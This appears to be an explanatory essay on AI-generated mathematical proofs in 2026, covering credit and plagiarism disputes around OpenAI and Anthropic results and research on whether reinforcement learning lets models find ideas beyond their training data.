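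The models tended to argue from first principles. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Proposition 18 of Book V, for example, states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. So because 2 is to 3 as 4 is to 6, 5 is to 3 as 10 is to 6. The human proof assumes that the proposition is false and derives a contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof verifies the claim directly from the definition of proportion. Telling Astra to prefer more advanced results made almost no difference.

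Some of this only reflects differences in citation, because Heath often leaves unstated a basic assumption that a model cites. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed the human route at a different level of detail, and 27% took a different route. Even in that 27%, nearly half of the additional results Opus cited were ones the human proof ultimately relied on.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared Lean proofs from 96 of OpenAI's projects with those in Mathlib, measuring how well they used intermediate claims. If a proof needs the same fifty-step argument three times, its author can write out all 150 steps or state the argument once and refer back to it. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of the savings available from avoiding such repetition, and OpenAI's achieved 31%. OpenAI's proofs also contained many intermediate claims that were used only once. As a result, 40% of OpenAI's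 proofs were longer than they would have been without any intermediate claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

Part of the gap comes from automatic tactics, which produce repetitive steps that no author could tidy up. Among proofs that didn't use these tactics, the figures were 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI. Mathlib is also an unusually polished standard, since reviewers shorten and rewrite its proofs before accepting them. For two human research projects written to prove particular theorems, the figures were 61% overall and 82% among proofs without automatic tactics.

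### Why a different style is not a new idea

Every theorem in the Euclid study is more than two thousand years old. The models' proofs differed consistently from Heath's, but they added nothing to what people know about geometry. The difference is still some evidence against simple copying, because the *Elements* was almost certainly in the models' training data, and copied proofs should have matched Heath's citations more closely.

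A proof's style can change while its idea stays the same. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib's source code and found that OpenAI's code was harder for the model to predict, but 76% of the difference came from names. Renaming a lemma makes a file less predictable without changing the mathematics. Replacing a citation with the steps behind it has much the same effect, and a program that compares citations could count the result as a different proof.

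A proof can also present a new idea in a conventional style. The square-of-dots proof would still have been new to the first person who thought of it, even if it were written in standard Mathlib style.

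## When the source of an idea cannot be traced

Comparing a proof with earlier ones can show that it is unusual, but not where the idea came from. Suppose nobody had ever published the square of dots, and a model produced it when someone asked for the sum of the first n odd numbers. The proof would be correct and new to the literature. The model might have thought of the dots itself, but there are other possibilities:

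- A teacher had drawn the dots in her unpublished notes, and the notes reached the model, perhaps because she had pasted them into a chatbot from the same company.
- The person writing the prompt had told the model to try drawing a picture.
- The training data contained an old school newsletter with the same drawing, but the company had never disclosed what was in the data.

Lean would accept the proof in every case. These possibilities can overlap, since private notes can end up in training data, but each requires different evidence to confirm or rule out. For instance, a record of the prompts would show the hint about drawing a picture but not the newsletter.

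### The ten results of August

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate. Its model Astra, which was not yet public, produced them. One solution settled an old question about groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a wheel. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of points can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes.

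The whole numbers under addition are sofic. Put 1,000 points around a circle and let each number k move every point k places clockwise. Moving 3 places and then 4 has the same effect as moving 7, so the rearrangements combine just as the numbers do. The match fails at 1,000, because moving 1,000 places returns every point to where it started, just as moving 0 places does. On a bigger circle, those two moves differ. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra found one that isn't.

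Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he read it the way he would read a human's paper. He and some colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

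Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University was much angrier about another of the ten, which improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and OpenAI's paper presented that argument as its own. Miller accused the company of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others" and said this pointed to research misconduct.

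OpenAI had announced that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but later corrected this wording. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas, but blamed the company's "big PR machine".

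Anyone can check a complaint about a published paper by comparing the two texts. But Liu notes that researchers in the field also raised the possibility that key ideas in the August results came from their unpublished work. Dated drafts could prove that they had the ideas first. Only OpenAI's records could show whether those drafts reached Astra, and the company's reply to Scientific American did not address that question. Astra and the researchers may instead have started from the same published papers and taken the same next step.

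### Yang–Mills and the missing credit

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. They had relied on it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. In October OpenAI produced such a proof for the pure theory, which leaves out matter, and gave it to a committee of five experts.

The committee held the proof back while checking it. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, describes weeks of frustration among mathematicians before part of the material went online on 10 November. The committee released the rest on 25 November, with a statement by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) of their findings, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

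One problem was that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, a test of whether a rule doubles numbers would be too weak if it only checked that applying the rule to a sum gives the same answer as applying it to each number and adding the results. Doubling passes this test, but so does a rule that turns every number into 0. The committee wrote stronger tests for the Yang–Mills proof, and it passed them.

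The other problem was that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". Douglas and colleagues did not name that work in the statement or accuse anyone of copying. Their finding means that the construction draws on more human work than OpenAI's material acknowledged, but it doesn't show how large a step the model added. Specialists in the field took weeks to reach even this conclusion.

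### The forced Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. There is a $1 million prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Liu, mathematicians expected the version without a force to be much harder.

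Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described a year of work on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Jacobian counterexample. The two had used AI tools to prove a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years building such flows with pencil and paper. Gamburd also says that OpenAI's model assembled its strategy from this human programme.

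Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from his work with Alpöge. Because the two had kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, he also asked whether private material there had played a role, but he did not claim to know that it had.

OpenAI said it began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had fallen. It spent millions of dollars and used about 10,000 agents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different". Sébastien Bubeck said in TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* that OpenAI saw none of the pair's work before they released it, and that his team lacked the expertise in fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics.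 His colleague Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web.

However, the company wrote that it could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. De-identifying data means removing whatever links it to a person, which protects users but probably also makes it harder to tell later whose drafts a model learned from.

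The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent [Alpöge] removed from authorship". Bubeck says he "never ever" asked for this for Alpöge's own work. By his account, they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he said "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". Buckmaster took a remark about ruining his career as a threat, and Bubeck has apologised for what he called an "extremely poor choice of words". The conversations were private, and according to TNW, no independent process has tested either account.

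They also dispute how much people helped the model. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input", which Buckmaster says was untrue. Bubeck's point about expertise makes it less likely that his team supplied mathematical ideas, but someone can pass on a useful hint without understanding it. Hearing that a problem has been solved is a reason to keep trying, and hearing which version someone worked on greatly narrows the search. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its attempt, so the disagreement is over whether it heard anything more specific.

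If the proofs differ as much as Altman and Bubeck say, OpenAI's model is unlikely to have copied the pair's drafts wholesale. But a hint about direction could still lead to a very different proof. The comparison also depends on which version of OpenAI's proof one uses. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one, according to Torres's (2026) summary of their work in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

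### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for the version without a force. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much stronger result than the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI had proved in October. The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and help describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

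There was no paper, only a four-page note and a Lean library of 17 million lines, which Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the library is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Many reports added that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages. Alpöge later apologised and explained that this figure had been a joke, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026) in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤*.

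The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day, but the note didn't help specialists much. One told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly series on AI and mathematics, that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

Alpöge gave Claude generous credit, writing that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that he had kept up or led for part of the work, but it leaves unclear who proposed the central idea. Quanta Magazine judged that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Drawing on Quanta's coverage, Torres also contrasts this months-long collaboration with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. An expert who works on a problem this famous for several months has many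 ideas about it, and some of the best may be a sentence long.

People have since made the proof shorter and somewhat easier to study. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof on 25 November. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and a more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Both prove the same five theorems.

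Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI models. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a certain sum over prime powers (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on), together with two other estimates that it proves using results from the literature. It then reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof leaves no doubt about the theorem, but as of late November nobody had published a complete readable proof.

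Early readers recognised some of the proof's ingredients. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it used much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other subjects. These descriptions could fit either a recombination on an enormous scale or a proof with one unprecedented idea surrounded by standard theory. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, they looked forward to work explaining its "new ideas", but did not identify any.

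Another attempt at the same theorem became public that day, when Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Masullo's approach as distinct. The coincidence is a reason for caution in the other disputes too. Somebody is nearly always working privately on a famous problem, so similar timing is weak evidence that an idea passed from one attempt to another.

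### What a certificate leaves out

A Lean proof can make people certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true without showing them whether the method is new, because it records only which statements follow from which. Readers can use it to list every definition and theorem the argument depends on, and Rubinstein's draft includes a census of the published results among them. But advice such as "look for a counterexample" or "let the degree of the field grow" is not a theorem, so it need not appear in the code. Specialists had lacked advice of that kind in the unit distance problem.

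Gamburd quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that understanding a route requires knowing the reasons for taking it, as well as knowing that it is free of obstacles. A certificate shows only that a result is correct. To judge whether a method is new, experts need an account in which they can recognise the main idea, and then they must search for precedents. Even if they find none, the idea could have come from the model, its user or an unpublished draft.

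The size of a formal proof doesn't help either. Sernau and colleagues removed more than 99% of the lines from the original 17-million-line proof without changing what it proves, so most of those lines can't have been essential to the theorem.

### Who signs, and what they disclose

The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, calls on them to disclose their use of AI and states that "credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans". *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* quotes the declaration's warning that models trained on published work often "do not properly cite the human works they synthesize". About half of all new mathematics papers now disclose an AI contribution, according to Quanta, although the share that had AI help is probably higher.

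Timothy Gowers accepts that the unit distance disproof used difficult human mathematics, but he doesn't think a human should get credit for the solution itself. OpenAI has put only its own name on its results since May. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts that an earlier post there named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the unit distance proof, and that Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Crediting the whole company may be fair, but it makes it harder for readers to find out who suggested what.

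If readers know only that AI took part in a proof, they can't tell where the proof's ideas came from. A complete set of prompts, including the early exploratory ones, would show what people told the model. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck offered to share OpenAI's prompts. For the Riemann hypothesis, the equivalent would be months of messages between Alpöge and Claude.

Transcripts of the model's work would show when the decisive idea first appeared and what the model had just read. But they would not show whether the model had absorbed that idea in training, which is why Google DeepMind's researchers worried about unconscious plagiarism in their solutions to Erdős problems.

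Data cutoffs would help with that if they covered every stage of training, including any later training on user conversations. Axios reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default and that people with personal accounts can opt out. TNW therefore lists several facts that could settle the matter, including which products and plans Buckmaster and Alpöge used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain.

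Failed attempts can also help show where an idea came from. The model probably worked the idea out if it developed through a series of related failures, while recall or a hint is more likely if it appeared fully formed in the first few lines. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic disclosed 650 unsuccessful ideas behind Claude's August result on the zeta function, from two sessions that produced 31 million tokens. OpenAI disclosed less about its ten August results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the model, the software, a running time of one week and a computing cost of about $2,000, which excludes the human work around it. For the October release, Liu reports a total of about 4,000 attempted problems. These numbers help in estimating success rates, but only the content of the attempts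 could show how an idea developed.

For Navier–Stokes, the most direct test would be to give the same prompts to a version of the model whose training ended before Buckmaster and Alpöge first put their drafts into Codex. If that version still found a proof, the model didn't need the drafts. If it failed, the cause could be the missing drafts, or the older version might be worse at mathematics.

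## Whether training sets a limit on what a model can find

Some people think nobody needs transcripts to know where a model's ideas come from, because they can only come from its training data. In a survey of mathematicians' attitudes to AI, Liu describes a camp that expects AI to reach a ceiling, in one version because it "can never leave the convex hull of its training data". The argument behind that phrase goes roughly like this:

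- A language model learns a probability distribution over text that people wrote.
- It outputs what is likely under that distribution.
- So it can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between things people have already written.

The first premise leaves out reinforcement learning, and the second is true of single words but not of whole proofs. The conclusion also depends on what "interpolate" means.

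### What the convex hull is

A shape is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) defines the convex hull of a set of points as the smallest convex set that contains them all. For numbers on a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For three points in the plane, it is the triangle with those corners. On this definition, a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull of its training points and extrapolates when it lies outside.

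With many dimensions, a new point is almost always outside the convex hull of the training data. To be inside, it must at least lie between the smallest and largest training values in every coordinate. With 1,000 random training points, a new point from the same source passes this test for a single coordinate 99.8% of the time. It passes for all of 1,000 independent coordinates only 13.5% of the time, and for all of 10,000 about twice in a billion. Even a point that passes may be outside the hull, because the hull is smaller than the box formed by these ranges. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun concluded that with more than 100 dimensions, interpolation "almost surely never happens".

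Text is an even clearer case. Computers store it as strings of 0s and 1s, and each string of a given length corresponds to a corner of a cube with one dimension per digit. In two dimensions the cube is a square, and the hull of the corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) is a triangle that leaves out (1, 1). In any number of dimensions, no corner lies in the hull of the others. So any text that doesn't appear exactly in the training data is outside the hull, even if it differs only by a typing error.

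The definition may make more sense for the numbers that a network computes internally. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most test examples did lie inside the hull in the last layer before the output. But an example's distance from the training data predicted accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that test images lay outside the hull of the training images but much closer to it than random data.

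The literal claim is therefore false for text. It may be true inside a network, but it has little bearing on discovery, because a result can lie between known examples and still be new, just as 7 lies between 0 and 10 whether or not anyone has written it down. A more plausible claim is that models do well only near what people have already done. That claim concerns distance from existing work and doesn't imply a boundary that models can't cross.

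### Likely words, unlikely proofs

A model favours likely words, but a long text made of likely words can be extremely unlikely as a whole. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁶. A series of ordinary steps can therefore lead to a result nobody has found before. Astra's proof of Erdős problem #548, a familiar kind of counting argument, is an example.

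A model can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time, and at least one of 5,000 will succeed more than 99% of the time. This is useful when a checker can pick out the rare correct attempt.

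The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model succeeds on 0.2% of attempts at half the problems in a set and never solves the other half, its average success rate is still 0.1%. But its chance of solving a randomly chosen problem in 1,000 attempts is only 43%, and more attempts cannot raise that above 50%.

Failures are also hard to interpret. Astra failed on most of Bloom's conjectures, but it made only about three attempts at each of those. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts would still fail three times in a row 73% of the time. A success rate of one in a trillion, however, is of no practical use. The important questions are which problems have a success rate that low, and whether training can raise it.

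### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning uses a checker's results to change how likely a model is to produce each output. In 2025 researchers began to dispute whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Both sides use a measure called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and researchers use pass@k for a large k, such as 256, to estimate which problems a model can solve at all.

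Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts.

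With that many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 school-level word problems that the base model had solved but rarely got right, it had produced at least one valid argument. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. On the two competition problems they tested, these solutions were among the kind that the base model was already most likely to write. They concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

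Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they note that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

More recent work supports part of this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model had failed them when it always chose the most probable next token. With random sampling, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. Much of the benefit of short training came from formatting the answers properly, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement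 learning can only "exploit, preserve, or collapse" what the base model already contains.

### Problems the base model never solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) objects that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes the estimated pass@256 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems.

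Researchers tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and penalised those attempts, the model's pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

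A more refined version of this method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, an American competition, from 53.3% to 63.3%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so this means three more problems solved. On three other benchmarks the method only matched or slightly beat the base model. 256 failures also don't prove that a problem was out of reach, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

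Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They based their tasks on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots that carry coloured tape, and invented a programming language for it so that the training data could not contain solutions in that language. One family of tasks required a program that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

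Ordinary training failed too, because every attempt scored zero. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test case a program handled correctly. This alone left the share of fully correct programs below 1%, but it gave the model a few successes to learn from. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more training steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

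Nobody had shown the model a solution, so this is hard to call sharpening in any useful sense. But people wrote the test cases and chose to give partial credit, and the same training method failed on a harder family of tasks. Practising on easier tasks first also worked, but only when those tasks used similar ideas. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, earlier work in which prolonged training extended a model's abilities on puzzles that its base model did badly on.

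Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got past the same obstacle by using worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on 20 solutions to problems near or beyond its limit, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can move the limit, but not that a model can move it by itself, because the new ideas came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions expanded what a model could solve.

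### Why sharpening can be enough

The distinction between sharpening and adding ability matters less for long proofs. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model finds each one 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of finding the whole proof is 1 in 10²⁰. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, that chance rises to about 12%. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already find, but the model can now prove a theorem it would almost never have proved before.

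Yue and colleagues' result is difficult to apply to the proofs of 2026. Their base models could reach the same answers within a few hundred attempts because the problems were fairly short. The models in these experiments have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and none of the experiments tests a system that has settled a famous conjecture.

### Testing Boden's three kinds of creativity

Raising the success rate on familiar steps may not help when a problem needs an unfamiliar one. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, designed a test of this around Margaret Boden's three ways of having new ideas. They trained models on one sort of problem and tested them on another:

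- **Exploring.** The model learns to count rectangles in an eight-sided figure and then has to count them in a twelve-sided one.
- **Combining.** It learns to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transforming.** It learns to count the words one can spell with a few letters by going through the cases. It then gets a problem where a different approach is much better.

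In one problem of the last sort, the task is to count the words of length n that can be spelled with n − 1 copies each of three letters. Going through the cases soon becomes tedious. It is faster to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of the same letter. For n = 5, that gives 243 − 3 = 240.

Reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems helped a 7-billion-parameter model most with exploring, which means solving harder versions of a problem. Accuracy on the harder versions rose by 53 percentage points for one family of logic puzzles but only 8 for geometry. The model improved much less at combining skills. It often mastered two skills separately but still couldn't use them together, and it didn't improve at all on the polynomial divisor problem.

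Accuracy on transforming stayed near zero in most settings. It rose noticeably in only one, by 10 points, and there the model was still using the old approach on cases easy enough for that approach to work. In another setting, training lowered accuracy by 30 points, apparently because it had reinforced the familiar tactic.

The later Manufactoria study included a similar test, in which a model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. This time, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two separately learned skills, compared with almost none before training. The researchers suggest that merging the parts of two programs is often enough to combine them, whereas combining two mathematical strategies may require a new step of reasoning. The model's success rate on transforming problems again stayed near zero.

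These results come from small models after narrow training, so they are poor evidence of a permanent limit. The strongest general models in the OMEGA study date from early 2025, before any general model had reached olympiad gold. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem #1196 by abandoning the specialists' usual approach, a much harder change than switching from cases to subtraction.

OMEGA's version of transforming is also less demanding than Boden's. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a textbook technique, so a model that switches to it has only changed its tactics. Kekulé's benzene ring met Boden's stricter standard because it changed what counts as a solution.

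### A theorem about generating and checking

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study the limits of discovery mathematically. They model a system that generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on what it has kept. Their main theorem concerns a finite collection of valid results. If the system starts without any false results, it will eventually find every valid one, with probability 1, under four conditions:

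- It never loses a valid result that it has found.
- For each result it hasn't found, the chances of generating it in each round add up to infinity.
- The checker accepts each valid result with at least some fixed probability above zero.
- The checker never accepts anything false.

The second condition is the least obvious. If the chance of generating a given proof is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chances add up to infinity. The chance that the system has still not found the proof is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which shrinks towards zero. But if the chances are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only 1/2, and the system has about a 58% chance of never finding the proof.

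Retraining can cause this failure. Suppose two proofs start equally likely, the system finds one first, and each round of retraining doubles that proof's probability relative to the other's. After 30 rounds, the other proof is about a billion times less likely. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that a system can avoid this if each update also pulls it back towards a fixed starting distribution, because no probability can then drift too far from its starting value. They mention reusing the original data as one way to do this. AlphaProof's training did something similar by mixing in human proofs.

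They describe an "exploration barrier", which is the closest thing in their work to the interpolation argument. If retraining never makes an impossible output possible, the system can only find results that it could have generated at the start. This rules out very little in principle for a language model, which gives almost any text a probability above zero. The practical barrier is that some results are too improbable to appear in any feasible number of attempts. A person's hint can help by making such results more likely.

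The theorem guarantees eventual success, but not within a reasonable time. Under an additional assumption about how quickly the probabilities of the rarer results fall, the work needed to find D different results grows in proportion to D raised to a power α greater than 1. If α is 2, for example, finding ten times as many results takes a hundred times as much work.

An imperfect checker causes more trouble as the easy results run out. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a new valid result, nearly all the others are false, and the checker wrongly accepts one false candidate in 10,000. About 9% of the new results it accepts are false. If only one candidate in a million is new and valid, about 99% are false. Retraining the model on the accepted results makes similar errors more common. Checking proofs in Lean largely avoids this problem.

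### What the proofs of 2026 rule out

Language models have now proved many theorems that people hadn't, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Any one of these refutes the interpolation argument, which implies that no language model can prove a theorem that people haven't already proved. It is less certain whether models can also go beyond known methods. The best evidence that they can is the strange code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

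Despite these successes, models have limits, and some have nothing to do with training data. Liu gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. No person or model can prove or disprove it from the standard axioms, however many attempts they make.

Whether models can form new concepts is a more serious open question. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes abduction from deduction and induction. Deduction guarantees its conclusions, and induction finds patterns in data. The paper describes abduction as a creative leap that invents a cause for something surprising. Its main example is Einstein, who used thought experiments to arrive at new axioms.

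The proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about abduction in this sense, because each settled a statement that people had already formulated. *NOVA* doesn't resolve the question either, because it treats discoveries as separate items in a space fixed in advance and acknowledges that this leaves out conceptual reframing. Liu describes mathematicians who consider AI still weak at theory-building, but none of the arguments above shows that this weakness must last.

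Repeated sampling is also much less useful in fields that have no checker. A model might produce a correct and original argument once in 1,000 attempts, but someone would have to recognise it among 999 others that may be just as persuasive. People can do this, but they are slow and make mistakes, and *NOVA*'s analysis implies that those mistakes matter most when correct new answers are rare.

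## What each kind of result supports about reaching abstract truths beyond human data

People who argue about whether AI can go beyond human data often have different claims in mind, and evidence for a modest claim can look like evidence for an ambitious one. Here are five claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A system can state a truth that no human had stated, such as the sum of the first 48,271 odd numbers.
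2. It can reach a truth by a method no human had used. The square of dots would be an example if nobody had drawn it before.
3. It can form concepts or questions of its own. It might come up with the idea of a square number, or ask which other sums make regular shapes.
4. It can find truths in a field that has no checker.
5. It can find truths that don't follow from premises people already accept.

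The table shows which claims each kind of result supports.

| Kind of result | New truth | New method | Own concepts or questions | Truth with no checker | Truth from new premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten answer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fresh problem that people had solved | Indirectly | Weakly | No | Weakly | No |
| Checkable object | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Recombined proof | Yes | Not usually | No | No | No |
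| New method | Yes | Yes, unless a precedent turns up | Weakly | No | No |

Finding a forgotten answer supports none of the claims, because a person had already stated the truth and supplied the method. A rediscovery also adds nothing to human knowledge, but it is better evidence of what a system can do.

First Proof posed questions its contributors had already answered, so almost none of the theorems were new. But the systems couldn't have copied most of those answers, and the same ability should produce new truths when applied to an open question. A few of the arguments also differed from the contributors' own, though they mostly used known tools. Referees graded the proofs without a program, but this is only slight evidence that the systems can work without an automated checker, because the referees applied a standard that Lean could, in principle, enforce.

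Cap sets, Hadamard matrices and the Jacobian counterexample clearly support the claim that AI can find new truths. They are weak evidence about whether it can find new methods, because a finished object seldom shows how anyone found it. Proofs that recombine known ideas, such as the one for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, also establish new truths. They don't usually count as new methods, although specialists now use the combination behind Erdős problem #1196 as a tool.

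The code in the Unique Games proof is the best evidence for a new method. It is arguably a new concept too, but the system built it to answer a question people had posed, as was the case for nearly all the results so far. AlphaGeometry produced millions of theorems nobody had asked about, but they were chosen at random. It would be better evidence if an AI posed a question that mathematicians then found worth pursuing.

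The last two columns are nearly empty for different reasons. Every result in the table comes from mathematics, where people agree on how to check an answer, so the results could show little about fields that lack an agreed way to check answers. Evidence from other fields could change that. But no theorem can support the claim about new premises, because a proof derives its conclusion from premises people already accept.

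### What a checker corrects and what it assumes

A reliable check can show that the experts are wrong. Paul Erdős and most specialists believed the unit distance conjecture, and a system rewarded only for answers that specialists found plausible would have learned to defend it. The AI's counterexample convinced specialists despite their earlier belief because they could follow its steps.

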